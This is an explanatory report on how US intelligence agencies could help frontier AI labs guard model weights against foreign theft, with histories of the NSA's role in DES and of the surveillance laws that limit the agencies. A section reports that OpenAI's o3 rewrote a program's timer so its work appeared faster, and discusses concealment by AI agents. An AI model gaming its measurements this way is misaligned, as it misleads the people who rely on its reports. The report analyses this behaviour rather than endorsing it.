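# Intelligence agencies as partners for securing frontier AI against theft and foreign threats

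## The agencies, what they could protect, and the question about misalignment

The US intelligence community consists of 18 agencies and offices that collect and analyse intelligence. They mostly work to learn what foreign governments intend and to keep those governments' spies away from American secrets. Some now also work with companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Rival states would like to have these companies' models, and a company's security staff is a weak defence against a foreign intelligence service that can spend years on a theft and does not fear the police.

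Apart from espionage, the companies face the danger that a model may behave in ways its developer did not intend and does not want. It is much less clear whether intelligence agencies can help with this than whether they can help with theft.

### Who does what

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. It belongs to the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department. *Mission & Combat Support*, a short public account of the NSA's work, lists signals intelligence (the collection of foreign communications and other electronic signals) alongside the cybersecurity of US military systems, including the codes that secure weapons. The agency also supports "computer network operations", which include hacking. This combination of attack and defence is called the NSA's dual mission. The two halves can conflict, because the agency's eavesdroppers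 may want to exploit a flaw in a widely used program that its defenders want fixed. The NSA director also oversees the security of national security systems, the government computers that carry intelligence, military command and weapons. The agency must direct its eavesdropping at foreign targets, but it may advise American companies that want its help. In 2023 it opened an AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, partly for that purpose.

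The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, analyses what they and others report, and carries out covert action when the president directs it. It can do little at home. According to the intelligence community's public profile, *Central Intelligence Agency*, it has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers and no internal security functions. The CIA's list of myths about itself explains that Executive Order 12333 of 1981 lets its officers collect information on US citizens only for an authorised intelligence purpose, for example if they suspect someone of espionage. A CIA officer could not arrest an engineer in San Francisco who was copying files, though the agency might know which foreign service was paying the engineer.

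The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the other agencies. It was created in the reforms that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it runs no spy networks. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then its director, announced that she would cut nearly half of its staff, which had grown to almost 1,850, as Peterson (2025) reported in *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. The part of ODNI that matters most to AI companies is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC). Counterintelligence means finding and stopping foreign spying, including spying through insiders. By its own description, the NCSC develops the national counterintelligence strategy, ranks foreign threats, issues warnings and runs outreach to companies and universities. It does not handle arrests or criminal cases. Defense One's *ODNI expected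 to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) described a plan to reduce or close the centre, but it was still operating in September 2026. Meanwhile, the director's responsibilities have grown. President Trump put the current director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a White House task force on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* that Clayton would also serve as acting national cyber director.

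The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the agency with general authority to operate inside the United States. In its Cyber Strategy of September 2026, it calls itself the only member of the intelligence community with broad authority over both criminal and national security threats to the homeland. Executive Order 12333 also makes it responsible for counterintelligence inside the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025), the Bureau's Counterintelligence Division is charged with protecting advanced technologies as well as government secrets. This combination of powers is suited to dealing with the theft of an AI model, which is likely to be both a crime and a foreign intelligence operation. The Bureau can warn a company that it is a target, send specialists within hours of a serious break-in, and arrest the thief if he or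 she is within reach.

One of two civilian bodies that do related work is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security. CISA coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, in partnership with the private owners. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

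The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models. It was recently renamed CAISSI, with the final "SI" standing for "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's work as voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of their models, and assessments of what adversaries' systems can do. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CISA and CAISI don't recruit agents or intercept messages, so they depend on what companies show them, their own tests, and whatever the intelligence agencies choose to share.

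### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers, and the finished list holds what the model has learned. Training a frontier model can take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and retrain it slightly to remove the refusals its developer built in, and the developer has no way to get the copy back.

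The size of a model's weights gives some protection against theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Defenders who watch outgoing traffic have a chance to notice the transfer, and they can slow the connection to make it take longer.

Algorithmic secrets are what a company knows about building its model, including how to select training data, how to design the network, and which promising experiments failed. A rival who knows them can reach the same ability with less computing power. Such a secret may fit on one page, or in the memory of one researcher who changes jobs, so monitoring network traffic will not catch it.

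A foreign service can go after either kind of property over the network, by breaking into the computers of the company or a supplier. It can also work through an insider. "Insider threat" is the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it, whether for money, out of conviction, or because a foreign service is threatening relatives at home. The service can easily combine the two methods, for example by having an insider who never touches the weights plug in a device that lets hackers reach them.

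Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, requires no break-in. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make small ones that run cheaply. A rival can open accounts with the stronger model's public service, send a great many questions and train its own system on the answers. The rival's model then gains part of the stronger model's ability, although the rival never obtains the weights. Firewalls don't help, because the questions arrive through the public service. The developer has to pick out the suspicious customers from millions of ordinary ones, and a rival that spreads its questions over enough accounts, at several companies, can be hard for any single company to detect.

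### What an agency can offer a lab

The most straightforward service an agency can offer is technical help with security, because its staff break into foreign networks and know which defences hold up. An agency can tell a lab which flaws state hackers are currently using, try to break into the lab's systems with its consent, and advise on the design of the rooms and machines that hold the weights. The NSA says the purpose of its AI centre is to defend the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven" collaboration with industry and others. That intelligence gives agencies an advantage over commercial security firms, which also sell break-in tests but cannot read the attackers' messages.

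Counterintelligence is more about people. A lab can check a job applicant's degree and references, but it cannot find out whether the applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer, which the FBI may know. Since 2011 the NCSC has also housed the National Insider Threat Task Force, which it runs with the FBI. NCSC's *How We Work* divides counterintelligence into a defensive mission, which is to protect secrets by learning what adversaries want and how they try to get it, and an offensive one, which is to exploit, deceive or disrupt them. A company can do much of the defensive work, but offensive work, such as feeding false material to a known spy, is a job for a government.

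An agency can also assess what rivals can build. Companies and officials base decisions about speed, secrecy and export controls partly on how far behind they think China is, and an error in either direction is harmful. CAISI does some of this assessment publicly by testing Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and NIST lists evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 among its 2026 publications. That method covers only what Chinese companies have chosen to release. Human sources and intercepted messages could in principle reveal an unreleased model or an undeclared stock of chips.

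All three services assume an adversary. Somebody abroad wants the model, and the agency helps to frustrate them.

### A model that works against its developer

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described asking OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster without changing what the program did. In one attempt, o3 rewrote the timer used to measure the result, so that the program appeared fast whatever its real speed. The likely cause was ordinary training, in which a developer rewards a model for solutions that score well, and a trick that fools the scoring earns the same reward as honest work. Nobody had hacked o3 or slipped it bad instructions, and OpenAI had not set out to build a model that falsifies measurements.

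This is an example of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. A falsified timer does little harm, but the same tendency is more worrying in systems that write a company's code, hold its passwords and act for hours without supervision, especially if they are capable enough to hide what they are doing. Perfect security against theft would not have changed o3's behaviour, because its legitimate owner had accidentally introduced the fault into the weights.

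### Would secrecy help or hinder?

The case for doubting the agencies on misalignment starts with two traits that make them good at stopping spies, secrecy and a focus on foreign threats. An agency may know that a foreign service is after a lab because it reads that service's messages, and it can keep reading them only if the service doesn't find out. Officers who have spent a career on a few hostile services know their habits and can recognise them early.

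Misalignment involves no messages to intercept and nobody to arrest, so researchers look for it by experiment. They put a model in many situations, publish what it did, and wait for others to repeat the result or show that the test was flawed. These researchers are spread over rival companies, universities and foreign institutes, and most have no security clearance, so a classified finding reaches few of the people who could correct or use it. An agency would also have a reason to withhold the finding, because an enemy could exploit a known weakness in an American model. Staff whose mandate is foreign espionage will also tend to look for someone who tampered with the model, though in a case like o3's nobody did.

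Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gives this worry some substance. It set up a voluntary system in which companies offer the government early access to new models, for 30 days before release according to Breaking Defense (2026). The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA director, not a civilian regulator, makes the final decision on which models the system covers. A test of hacking ability measures what a model can do when told to hack, which is a poor guide to what it does without being told, and outsiders cannot check a classified score. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening the order,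 warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

The opposite claim is that only these agencies have the skill and standing to oversee the strongest models. The NSA claims "unparalleled capabilities", which is credible for hacking, because judging whether a model can break into a well-defended network takes people who have done it and examples too dangerous to publish. The civilian alternative, CAISI, is small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and by November 2026 it had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The FBI's budget for 2025 was $10.7 billion. A company can ignore an office of CAISI's size more easily than it can ignore the FBI or the NSA.

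Those who favour the agencies can also argue that misalignment is closer to their usual work than it seems. A model that conceals what it is doing resembles a disloyal employee, and counterintelligence officers have decades of practice with people who may be lying to them. They give each person as little access as the job allows, keep records that the person cannot alter, and sometimes leave bait to see who takes it. Much of this would work on an AI agent inside a company's network. These methods would be less useful for finding the cause of the misalignment, because insider programmes look for debts, grievances and foreign contacts, which a model does not have.

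The NSA defines AI security broadly, as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Taken literally, that would include what o3 did with its timer. But the agency introduces its centre by talking about adversaries and the "attack surface" that AI opens to them, so the natural reading is that the definition covers systems that someone hostile has made go wrong. Whether the NSA's work extends to misalignment depends largely on how it applies the definition in practice. An agency can be the country's best judge of whether a model could break into a power company and still have no one on staff whose job is to investigate why a model cheats.

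Civilian control does not guarantee openness. In June 2026 the administration directed CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November, CAISI officials were informally answering to a White House office, according to ABC News. Some public work continues, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task. Misalignment is also not clearly part of CAISI's mandate. The risks NIST names for its evaluations are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, although the centre's research blog has a post about AI agents that cheat on their tests.

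## 1973 to 1998: the Data Encryption Standard and the NSA's two missions

Secret advice was hard to judge long before AI. In the 1970s the NSA advised IBM on a cipher for general use, and cryptographers argued for about twenty years over whether the advice was honest. Enough of the record is now public to tell which of their suspicions were right.

### A cipher for general use

In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST, began looking for a cipher to protect sensitive but unclassified data. It had little choice but to ask the NSA for help. The bureau knew of fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the NSA, according to *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977).

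The bureau called for candidates in May 1973 and received none that met its criteria. IBM answered a second call in August 1974 with a descendant of Lucifer, a family of ciphers that Horst Feistel and his colleagues had designed at the company. A bank had asked IBM to protect its cash machines, because a thief who tapped the line could record and resend the message that releases the money. The NSA could have entered its own cipher but decided not to because "we felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust", an agency official explained in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011).

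The NSA reviewed IBM's cipher, IBM made changes, and in 1977 the bureau issued the result as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Banks adopted it, and it became the most widely used cipher in the world, according to NIST's official history, *Data Encryption Standard*.

In the autumn of 1974, before the bureau had published anything, a colleague told Whitfield Diffie, who later helped to invent public-key cryptography, that Lucifer was about to become a national standard. Diffie recalled in his *Foreword to Cracking DES* (1998) that he saw a dilemma for the NSA. If a strong cipher came into general use, the agency might be unable to read the messages, but if it endorsed a weak one and somebody found out, the scandal would hurt it badly. When the proposal appeared in March 1975, Diffie thought the agency had resolved the dilemma by choosing a method that looked sound but had a key that was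 a little short.

### What the key and the S-boxes do

A cipher like DES scrambles a message using a key, a string of bits known only to the sender and receiver. The rest of the method is public. DES splits each 64-bit block of the message into two halves and runs 16 rounds. Each round mixes one half with part of the key, passes the result through the S-boxes, adds the output to the other half and swaps the halves.

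An S-box, or substitution box, is a fixed lookup table. DES has eight, and each turns six bits into four. The first and last of the six bits pick one of four rows, and the middle four pick one of 16 columns. In one of the tables, for example, the input 110100 leads to the third row (outer bits 1 and 0) and the eleventh column (inner bits 1010). The entry there is 9, so the output is 1001 in binary.

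Apart from the S-boxes, every step in DES only moves bits around or adds them. Without the S-boxes, an attacker who had a few messages in both plain and encrypted form could write the cipher as a set of simple equations and solve them for the key. Much of the cipher's strength therefore depends on the values in the S-box tables, and a dishonest designer could choose them to leave a weakness that only he knew about. Cryptographers of the time called this a trap door, and it is now usually called a back door.

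### Fifty-six bits

A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 64-bit key would have had 256 times as many. An attacker who has both the plain and encrypted forms of a message can try keys until one turns the first into the second. Trying every 56-bit key on the bureau's own test equipment would have taken about 17,000 years, according to Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*.

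But a million chips, each searching its own share of the keys, would finish in a millionth of the time one chip would take. Diffie first estimated that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. By 1977, when he and Martin Hellman of Stanford published their analysis, they had lowered the estimate to $20 million and a day. To try every key in a day, each of the million chips would have to test about 830,000 keys a second.

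The officials and the company disagreed. Meissner reported that industry experts whom the bureau brought together in August 1976 put the cost of a one-day machine at several tens of millions of dollars and thought nobody could have one running before 1990. Walter Tuchman, who led the design at IBM, guessed $200 million and said nobody would ever build it. The gap between these figures matters less for the question of trust than it seems, because a large government could have afforded any of them. At a second workshop that September, Robert Morris of Bell Labs said he thought DES was adequate against people with purely economic motives but insecure against those with political or military aims.

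Manufacturers had a practical reason to resist a longer key. Motorola had indicated that making its chip 10 percent more complex would probably delay production by about two years. Most participants in the second workshop accepted 56 bits for business use, though they agreed that 64 would have been better.

### Secret design rules

The argument over the S-boxes was harder to settle because it did not depend on arithmetic. The tables were visibly not random. Tuchman told the September workshop that IBM had chosen them to make the cipher stronger, and had then discovered that its design principles overlapped with classified ones. The NSA asked IBM not to reveal those principles or describe the attacks it had tried on its own cipher.

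Several participants found this unacceptable in a public standard. John Scantlin, whose company Lexar was considering DES for large money transfers, complained that his staff knew how the algorithm worked but not why. Neil Sloane of Bell Labs wanted the bureau to replace the tables with random ones. Morris thought well-designed tables must be better than random ones, but the secrecy shocked him too. Julian Bigelow, who chaired the meeting, called the idea of a trap door foolish, but nobody there could show whether he was right.

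Scantlin had brought to the workshop a written analysis by Lexar that reported a good deal of regularity in the DES tables. Three-quarters of one S-box, for example, was redundant. Branstad and colleagues printed the NSA's written replies, which repeat several times, "Interesting structure but no security weakness has been discovered." The agency confirmed some of the design rules that Lexar had worked out, such as that a change in one input bit must change at least two output bits, but did not explain what the rules were for.

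In 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the NSA, investigated the agency's role in DES. Its staff interviewed people at the agency, the bureau and IBM, and examined more than 200 pages of documents. *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), a short public summary of the committee's classified study, concludes that the NSA "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way". The committee found that the agency had convinced IBM that a reduced key was sufficient and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, but that IBM had made the decisions. The committee declined to judge how long DES would hold out against a key search, though it reported that most of the scientists it consulted expected at least five to ten years.

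The committee's finding on the S-boxes has held up, but "convinced" understates the pressure the NSA put on IBM over the key. According to the agency's own internal history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), the NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher against everything except a search of all the keys, while pressing the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56. The NSA released the volume only in 2007, so a sceptic in 1978 had no way to check the committee's finding.

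### What the S-boxes were for

The explanation came from outside in 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a general method for attacking ciphers like DES, which they called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a few known places. Mixing in the key changes both messages in the same way, so the difference between them stays the same and the attacker can follow it without knowing the key.

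The S-boxes do alter the difference, but unevenly. For one S-box and one input difference, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences. An even spread would give each output difference two pairs, but one gets eight. An attacker can chain together the most likely differences from round to round, look for a pair of messages that ends up with the predicted difference, and use it to deduce part of the key.

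Differential cryptanalysis works well against many ciphers but barely helps against DES. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the S-boxes at IBM, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), where he published the rules the team had used to choose them. One rule allows at most eight of the 32 input pairs with a given difference to produce the same output difference. Others make small differences spread, so an attacker needs favourable results from many S-boxes at once.

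The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found holds over two rounds with a probability of 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234. Their attack needs it to hold over 12 rounds, or six times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 1.6 × 10^14. The attacker must get the target to encrypt roughly that many messages, more than a million gigabytes in total. Random tables, which Sloane had asked for, would have been much weaker.

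IBM's team had known about the technique since 1974. Coppersmith wrote that the team kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because publishing the design rules would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers. This would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries in code-breaking.

The sources differ on how much the NSA contributed to the strength of the S-boxes. According to NIST, Tuchman changed them to meet a security requirement he had not known about before, which suggests that the NSA supplied the requirement. Coppersmith credits IBM's own knowledge and says the agency gave technical advice. In both accounts, the NSA helped protect the S-boxes against an attack that the public would not hear of for another 15 years.

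In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui devised another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith conceded that a stricter version of one rule would have given better protection against it, and that as far as he could recall the team had not used the stricter version. Searching through the keys was still easier than using linear cryptanalysis.

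### The search machine

That search kept getting cheaper. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) gave a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. A smaller version that took a day to try every key would cost about $290,000. Diffie and Hellman had predicted a price of $200,000 by the late 1980s, so the price fell as they expected, but several years later.

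Officials continued to describe DES as very hard to break. At a House hearing in June 1997, the FBI director, Louis Freeh, asked the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need to decrypt one message. "64 bits, 7,000 years," Crowell replied. That may well have been right for a Cray, a general-purpose computer, but DES keys had 56 bits, and an attacker would use custom chips.

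The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, decided to build the machine and publish the plans. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives a budget of about $210,000 for the machine, in which an ordinary personal computer controlled some 1,500 custom chips. In July 1998 it found the key to a test message in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second and searching about a quarter of the possible keys. According to EFF, the decrypted message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". At its top speed the machine could have tried every 56-bit key in nine days and completed the 64-bit search in Crowell's answer in a little over six years.

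### Two missions and one reputation

According to the NSA official's account in Route Fifty, the agency wanted its review to ensure that no attack on the cipher was better than trying every key, and it wanted to make no unnecessary changes. DES met the first goal, but a cipher can do that with a key of any length, including one short enough for a rich government to find by trying every possibility. The agency could therefore keep its promise on the S-boxes and still leave itself able to break the cipher by searching for the key. No public evidence shows that it built a search machine in those years, but because its eavesdroppers had wanted a shorter key, it could not expect outsiders to trust its defenders' assurances.

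The critics were right about the key, which anyone could check with arithmetic. Checking the S-boxes required secret knowledge, and the critics were wrong about them. Some asked the bureau for random tables, which would have made DES weaker. The silence also hurt other designers. Differential methods broke FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, around 1990, and any American company that designed its own cipher in the 1980s was just as exposed unless it had learned of the technique.

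An AI company that takes the NSA's advice on guarding its model weights is in a better position than the users of DES were, because the agency gains nothing if China steals the weights. The company's and the agency's interests could conflict again if the NSA finds a flaw in a model that foreign governments also use, because its eavesdroppers might want to keep the flaw secret.

NIST used a different procedure to choose a replacement for DES. In 1997 it invited cryptographers anywhere to submit designs, and it received 21. It reviewed them publicly and by August 1999 had narrowed them to five, all with keys of at least 128 bits. NIST said this openness all but ruled out suspicion of secret trap doors, though the NSA's part in a later standard, the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, revived that suspicion.

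## Since 1975: the laws that limit intelligence agencies inside the United States

In 1976 the Senate created the committee that examined the NSA's part in DES in 1978. It did so on the advice of a temporary committee, led by Frank Church of Idaho, which spent 15 months in 1975 and 1976 going through the files of the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. The scandal that followed produced most of the rules that now govern how those agencies may treat American companies.

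Two of the Church Committee's findings were about the NSA. Under SHAMROCK, which ran from 1945 to 1975, three telegraph companies gave the agency and its military predecessors copies of international telegrams. No court had approved this, and by the end NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 messages a month. Under MINARET, which ran from 1967 to 1973, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies gave the NSA names to look for in the international messages it intercepted. Lew Allen, the NSA's director, told the committee that the lists had contained about 1,650 American names. Martin Luther King and Jane Fonda were among them. The committee concluded that the government had long watched people for their political views rather than any real threat to national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*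 (2025).

Telegraph executives had agreed to SHAMROCK, so it required no break-in. Some agreed after officials assured them in the late 1940s that the government would not prosecute, and their customers never knew. An AI company that works with the NSA is in a similar position because it also holds other people's messages. An agency's promise to act only with a company's consent protects the company but does little for the company's customers.

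### The CIA and Executive Order 12333

The National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, bars it from police and internal security work. The agency nevertheless ran a programme called CHAOS from 1967 to 1974, which compiled files on about 7,200 Americans while looking for foreign influence on the anti-war movement. Because of the 1947 ban, the CIA cannot demand records from an AI lab or investigate a suspicious engineer there. It can ask an engineer who has just returned from a conference in Beijing to talk about the trip, but the engineer can refuse. If the CIA learns from a source abroad that a foreign service has recruited someone at the lab, it must pass the case to the FBI.

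Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in December 1981, covers all of the intelligence agencies' work, including the interception abroad that Congress has mostly not regulated. It protects "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, and companies that are incorporated in the United States and not directed and controlled by a foreign government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are US persons. Under the Defense Department's published procedures, which bind the NSA, a subsidiary incorporated abroad is not a US person, even if an American company owns all of it. On that reading, Google DeepMind's British company is not a US person, though the NSA is unlikely to spy on the company because of the agency's close alliance with its British counterpart.

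Under the order, every intelligence agency needs an authorised purpose or the person's consent to collect information on US persons, and must follow procedures approved by the attorney general. Inside the United States, agencies must use the least intrusive technique that will work. Their officers may not join an American organisation without disclosing whom they work for, unless a further set of approved procedures allows it. The NSA therefore could not place an officer in a lab's security team under a cover story without such procedures. Agencies may, however, buy goods and services from American companies without revealing that they are the buyer.

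These limits are real but weaker than statutory ones, because a president can rewrite the order without asking Congress and a company cannot sue to enforce it.

### FISA and Section 702

Congress wrote its own rules for wiretapping in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. To get an order under the act, the government must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that there is probable cause to believe its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. If the FBI suspected that a lab's engineer was copying files for a foreign service, it would use FISA to tap the engineer's phone or secretly search their home. The order can also require others, such as a phone company or a landlord, to help and to keep quiet about it.

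The 1978 act did not cover foreigners abroad. The House Intelligence Committee (2023) explained that by 2008 many of them were using American internet companies, so the messages the NSA wanted were often on servers inside the United States. Congress responded with Section 702. Once a year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence submit their procedures to the court, which approves the procedures but not the individual targets. The government can then direct American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners it believes to be abroad. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an ODNI estimate of 349,823 such targets in 2025. Section 702 forbids targeting Americans or anyone inside the country. But when a target writes to an American, the NSA collects that message too, which officials call incidental collection.

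The government can give these directions only to an "electronic communication service provider". Until 2024 the definition covered phone companies, services that let people send messages, companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public, and other communication providers with access to messages. One company, whose name is still secret, argued that it was none of these. The court examined the company's services one by one, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and agreed in 2022. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2023. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, says the New York Times identified the company as a data centre for cloud computing.

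In April 2024 Congress added to the definition any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or that may do so. It exempted dwellings, public accommodation such as hotels, community facilities and places that serve food. The Brennan Center called the new wording "extremely—and deliberately—broad", and Goitein (2026), who works there, testified that the government could now compel "a dizzying range" of organisations to help. The Senate Intelligence Committee, however, said in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024) that the government will use the wording only for the type of company in the court case. The committee called the number of such companies "extremely small", and the Justice Department promised a report every six months on how it applies the definition. Those assurances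 are not in the definition. A court that found the definition clear would apply it as written, so the narrow reading depends on the Justice Department keeping its promise.

AI companies could fall under Section 702 even without the 2024 change. A public chatbot processes users' text on the company's computers and sends back an answer, which sounds much like selling computer processing to the public. The older parts of Section 702's definition of a covered provider come from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, and lawyers on a panel summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie agreed that many chatbots probably meet that act's terms. Stanford CIS (2026) examined a Homeland Security agent's affidavit seeking ChatGPT records. It inferred from the citations that the agent regarded OpenAI as a covered provider and the prompts and replies as stored communications, though an affidavit does not have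 the authority of a court ruling.

If the court kept deciding service by service, a lab could count as a provider when it runs a chatbot but not when it trains a model on machines that no customer uses. A data centre that rents space to the lab is harder to classify because the 2024 wording depends on access to equipment, and the same racks may store customers' chats. The government would use Section 702 to obtain a foreign customer's conversations and files, not the lab's weights or research notes.

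The public does not know whether the government has already used it on an AI company. Anthropic reported receiving between 0 and 99 national security demands in 2024, and OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025. The law allows companies to publish only ranges, and both of these include zero.

### A law that has expired and still operates

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force last until they expire, and lawmakers and congressional aides have said the court approved a one-year order in March. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. Until then, providers risk being held in contempt if they refuse to help and remain protected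 from lawsuits if they comply. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally have to seek a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause. Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

Leading members of both parties want to restore the law before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which more than 25 civil society groups wrote to oppose in November. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics will not support renewal without major reform. Their main demand is that the FBI get a warrant before it searches the collected messages for an American's name or address. The FBI ran 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022.

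Courts disagree about whether the government needs a warrant to search for Americans' communications in data it has already collected under Section 702. In February 2025 a federal judge in New York held, in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, that the Constitution presumptively requires one. The surveillance court had held the opposite in 2024. The New York case was before an appeals court for the second time when the Congressional Research Service published *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* in March 2026. Opponents of a warrant requirement argue, as CSIS's *Section 702* does, that the government may read "information it already lawfully owns".

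This dispute matters to AI labs because analysts may search for a US person who is not a suspect. For example, an analyst might search for a lab's name or internet addresses to find out whether foreign hackers have been discussing it. A strict warrant rule would make that difficult, because a judge would ask for evidence against a company that is only a victim. The version that failed in the House on a 212–212 vote in April 2024 had exceptions for searches to which the person consents and for searches that use known traces of malicious software. Under a consent exception like this one, a lab could agree to let the government search for threats against it.

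### Whose computers the NSA director can give orders about

In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers that held sensitive but unclassified information. Congress reversed much of this with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act made the National Bureau of Standards, soon to become NIST, responsible for security standards on civilian federal systems, with the NSA as its technical adviser. The NSA remained responsible for national security systems. Congress has since replaced the act but kept this division of responsibility. Neither agency gained authority over private networks, so an AI lab that follows NIST's security guidance on its own systems normally does so by choice or because a contract requires it.

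The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 June 2026 known as NSPM-12, sets the current rules for the NSA's role in protecting these systems. It rescinded the directives of 1990 and 2022 that had governed the subject. When a national security system faces a serious threat, the NSA director may issue an emergency directive to "the head of an agency". The agency must then take whatever lawful action the directive calls for, including on systems that "another entity" runs on its behalf. The director may examine a national security system for weaknesses only after telling the chief information officer of the agency responsible for it. The systems' owners can get technical help "upon request".

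A lab may well be such an entity. If it runs a model for the Department of War on a classified network, an NSA directive about that network would reach the lab through the department. But the director can only offer advice about the lab's own network, where the lab trains models and keeps the master copy of the weights, because the lab runs that network for itself. Both networks may hold the same weights, and a thief would prefer to attack the one with weaker defences.

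The boundary could become less clear. NSPM-12 takes its definition of covered systems from statutes that also include some contractor-run systems if a breach would cripple the mission of the military or the intelligence agencies. If a lab's ordinary cloud service became essential to the military, lawyers might dispute whether the lab was operating it for itself or on the department's behalf. Export controls and the power to exclude suppliers give the government other kinds of leverage over a lab, but neither puts the NSA in charge of the lab's network defenses.

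### Warning a lab

Suppose the NSA is intercepting the traffic of a server in Asia that a foreign intelligence service uses. An analyst reads a message in which one hacker tells another that he has an administrator's password at an American AI lab.

The NSA needs no court order to intercept the message if it does so abroad and targets foreigners, because Executive Order 12333 covers the interception. If the hackers had used an American email service, the agency could have obtained the message through Section 702. According to a fact sheet from House Intelligence Committee Democrats, that law's targets include hackers, and it captures information on a US person, including a company, only when a target is communicating with or about that person. Here the hackers were talking about the lab. The analyst can keep reading the hackers' messages but cannot start intercepting the lab's.

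Minimisation rules limit how long an agency may keep information about US persons and whom it may share that information with. The attorney general approves the rules, and the surveillance court also reviews those for Section 702. An NSA report would normally refer to a lab only as "a US company". The published rules allow the agency to name a US person in certain cases, such as when they appear to be the target of a foreign intelligence service, so the NSA can tell the FBI which lab it is.

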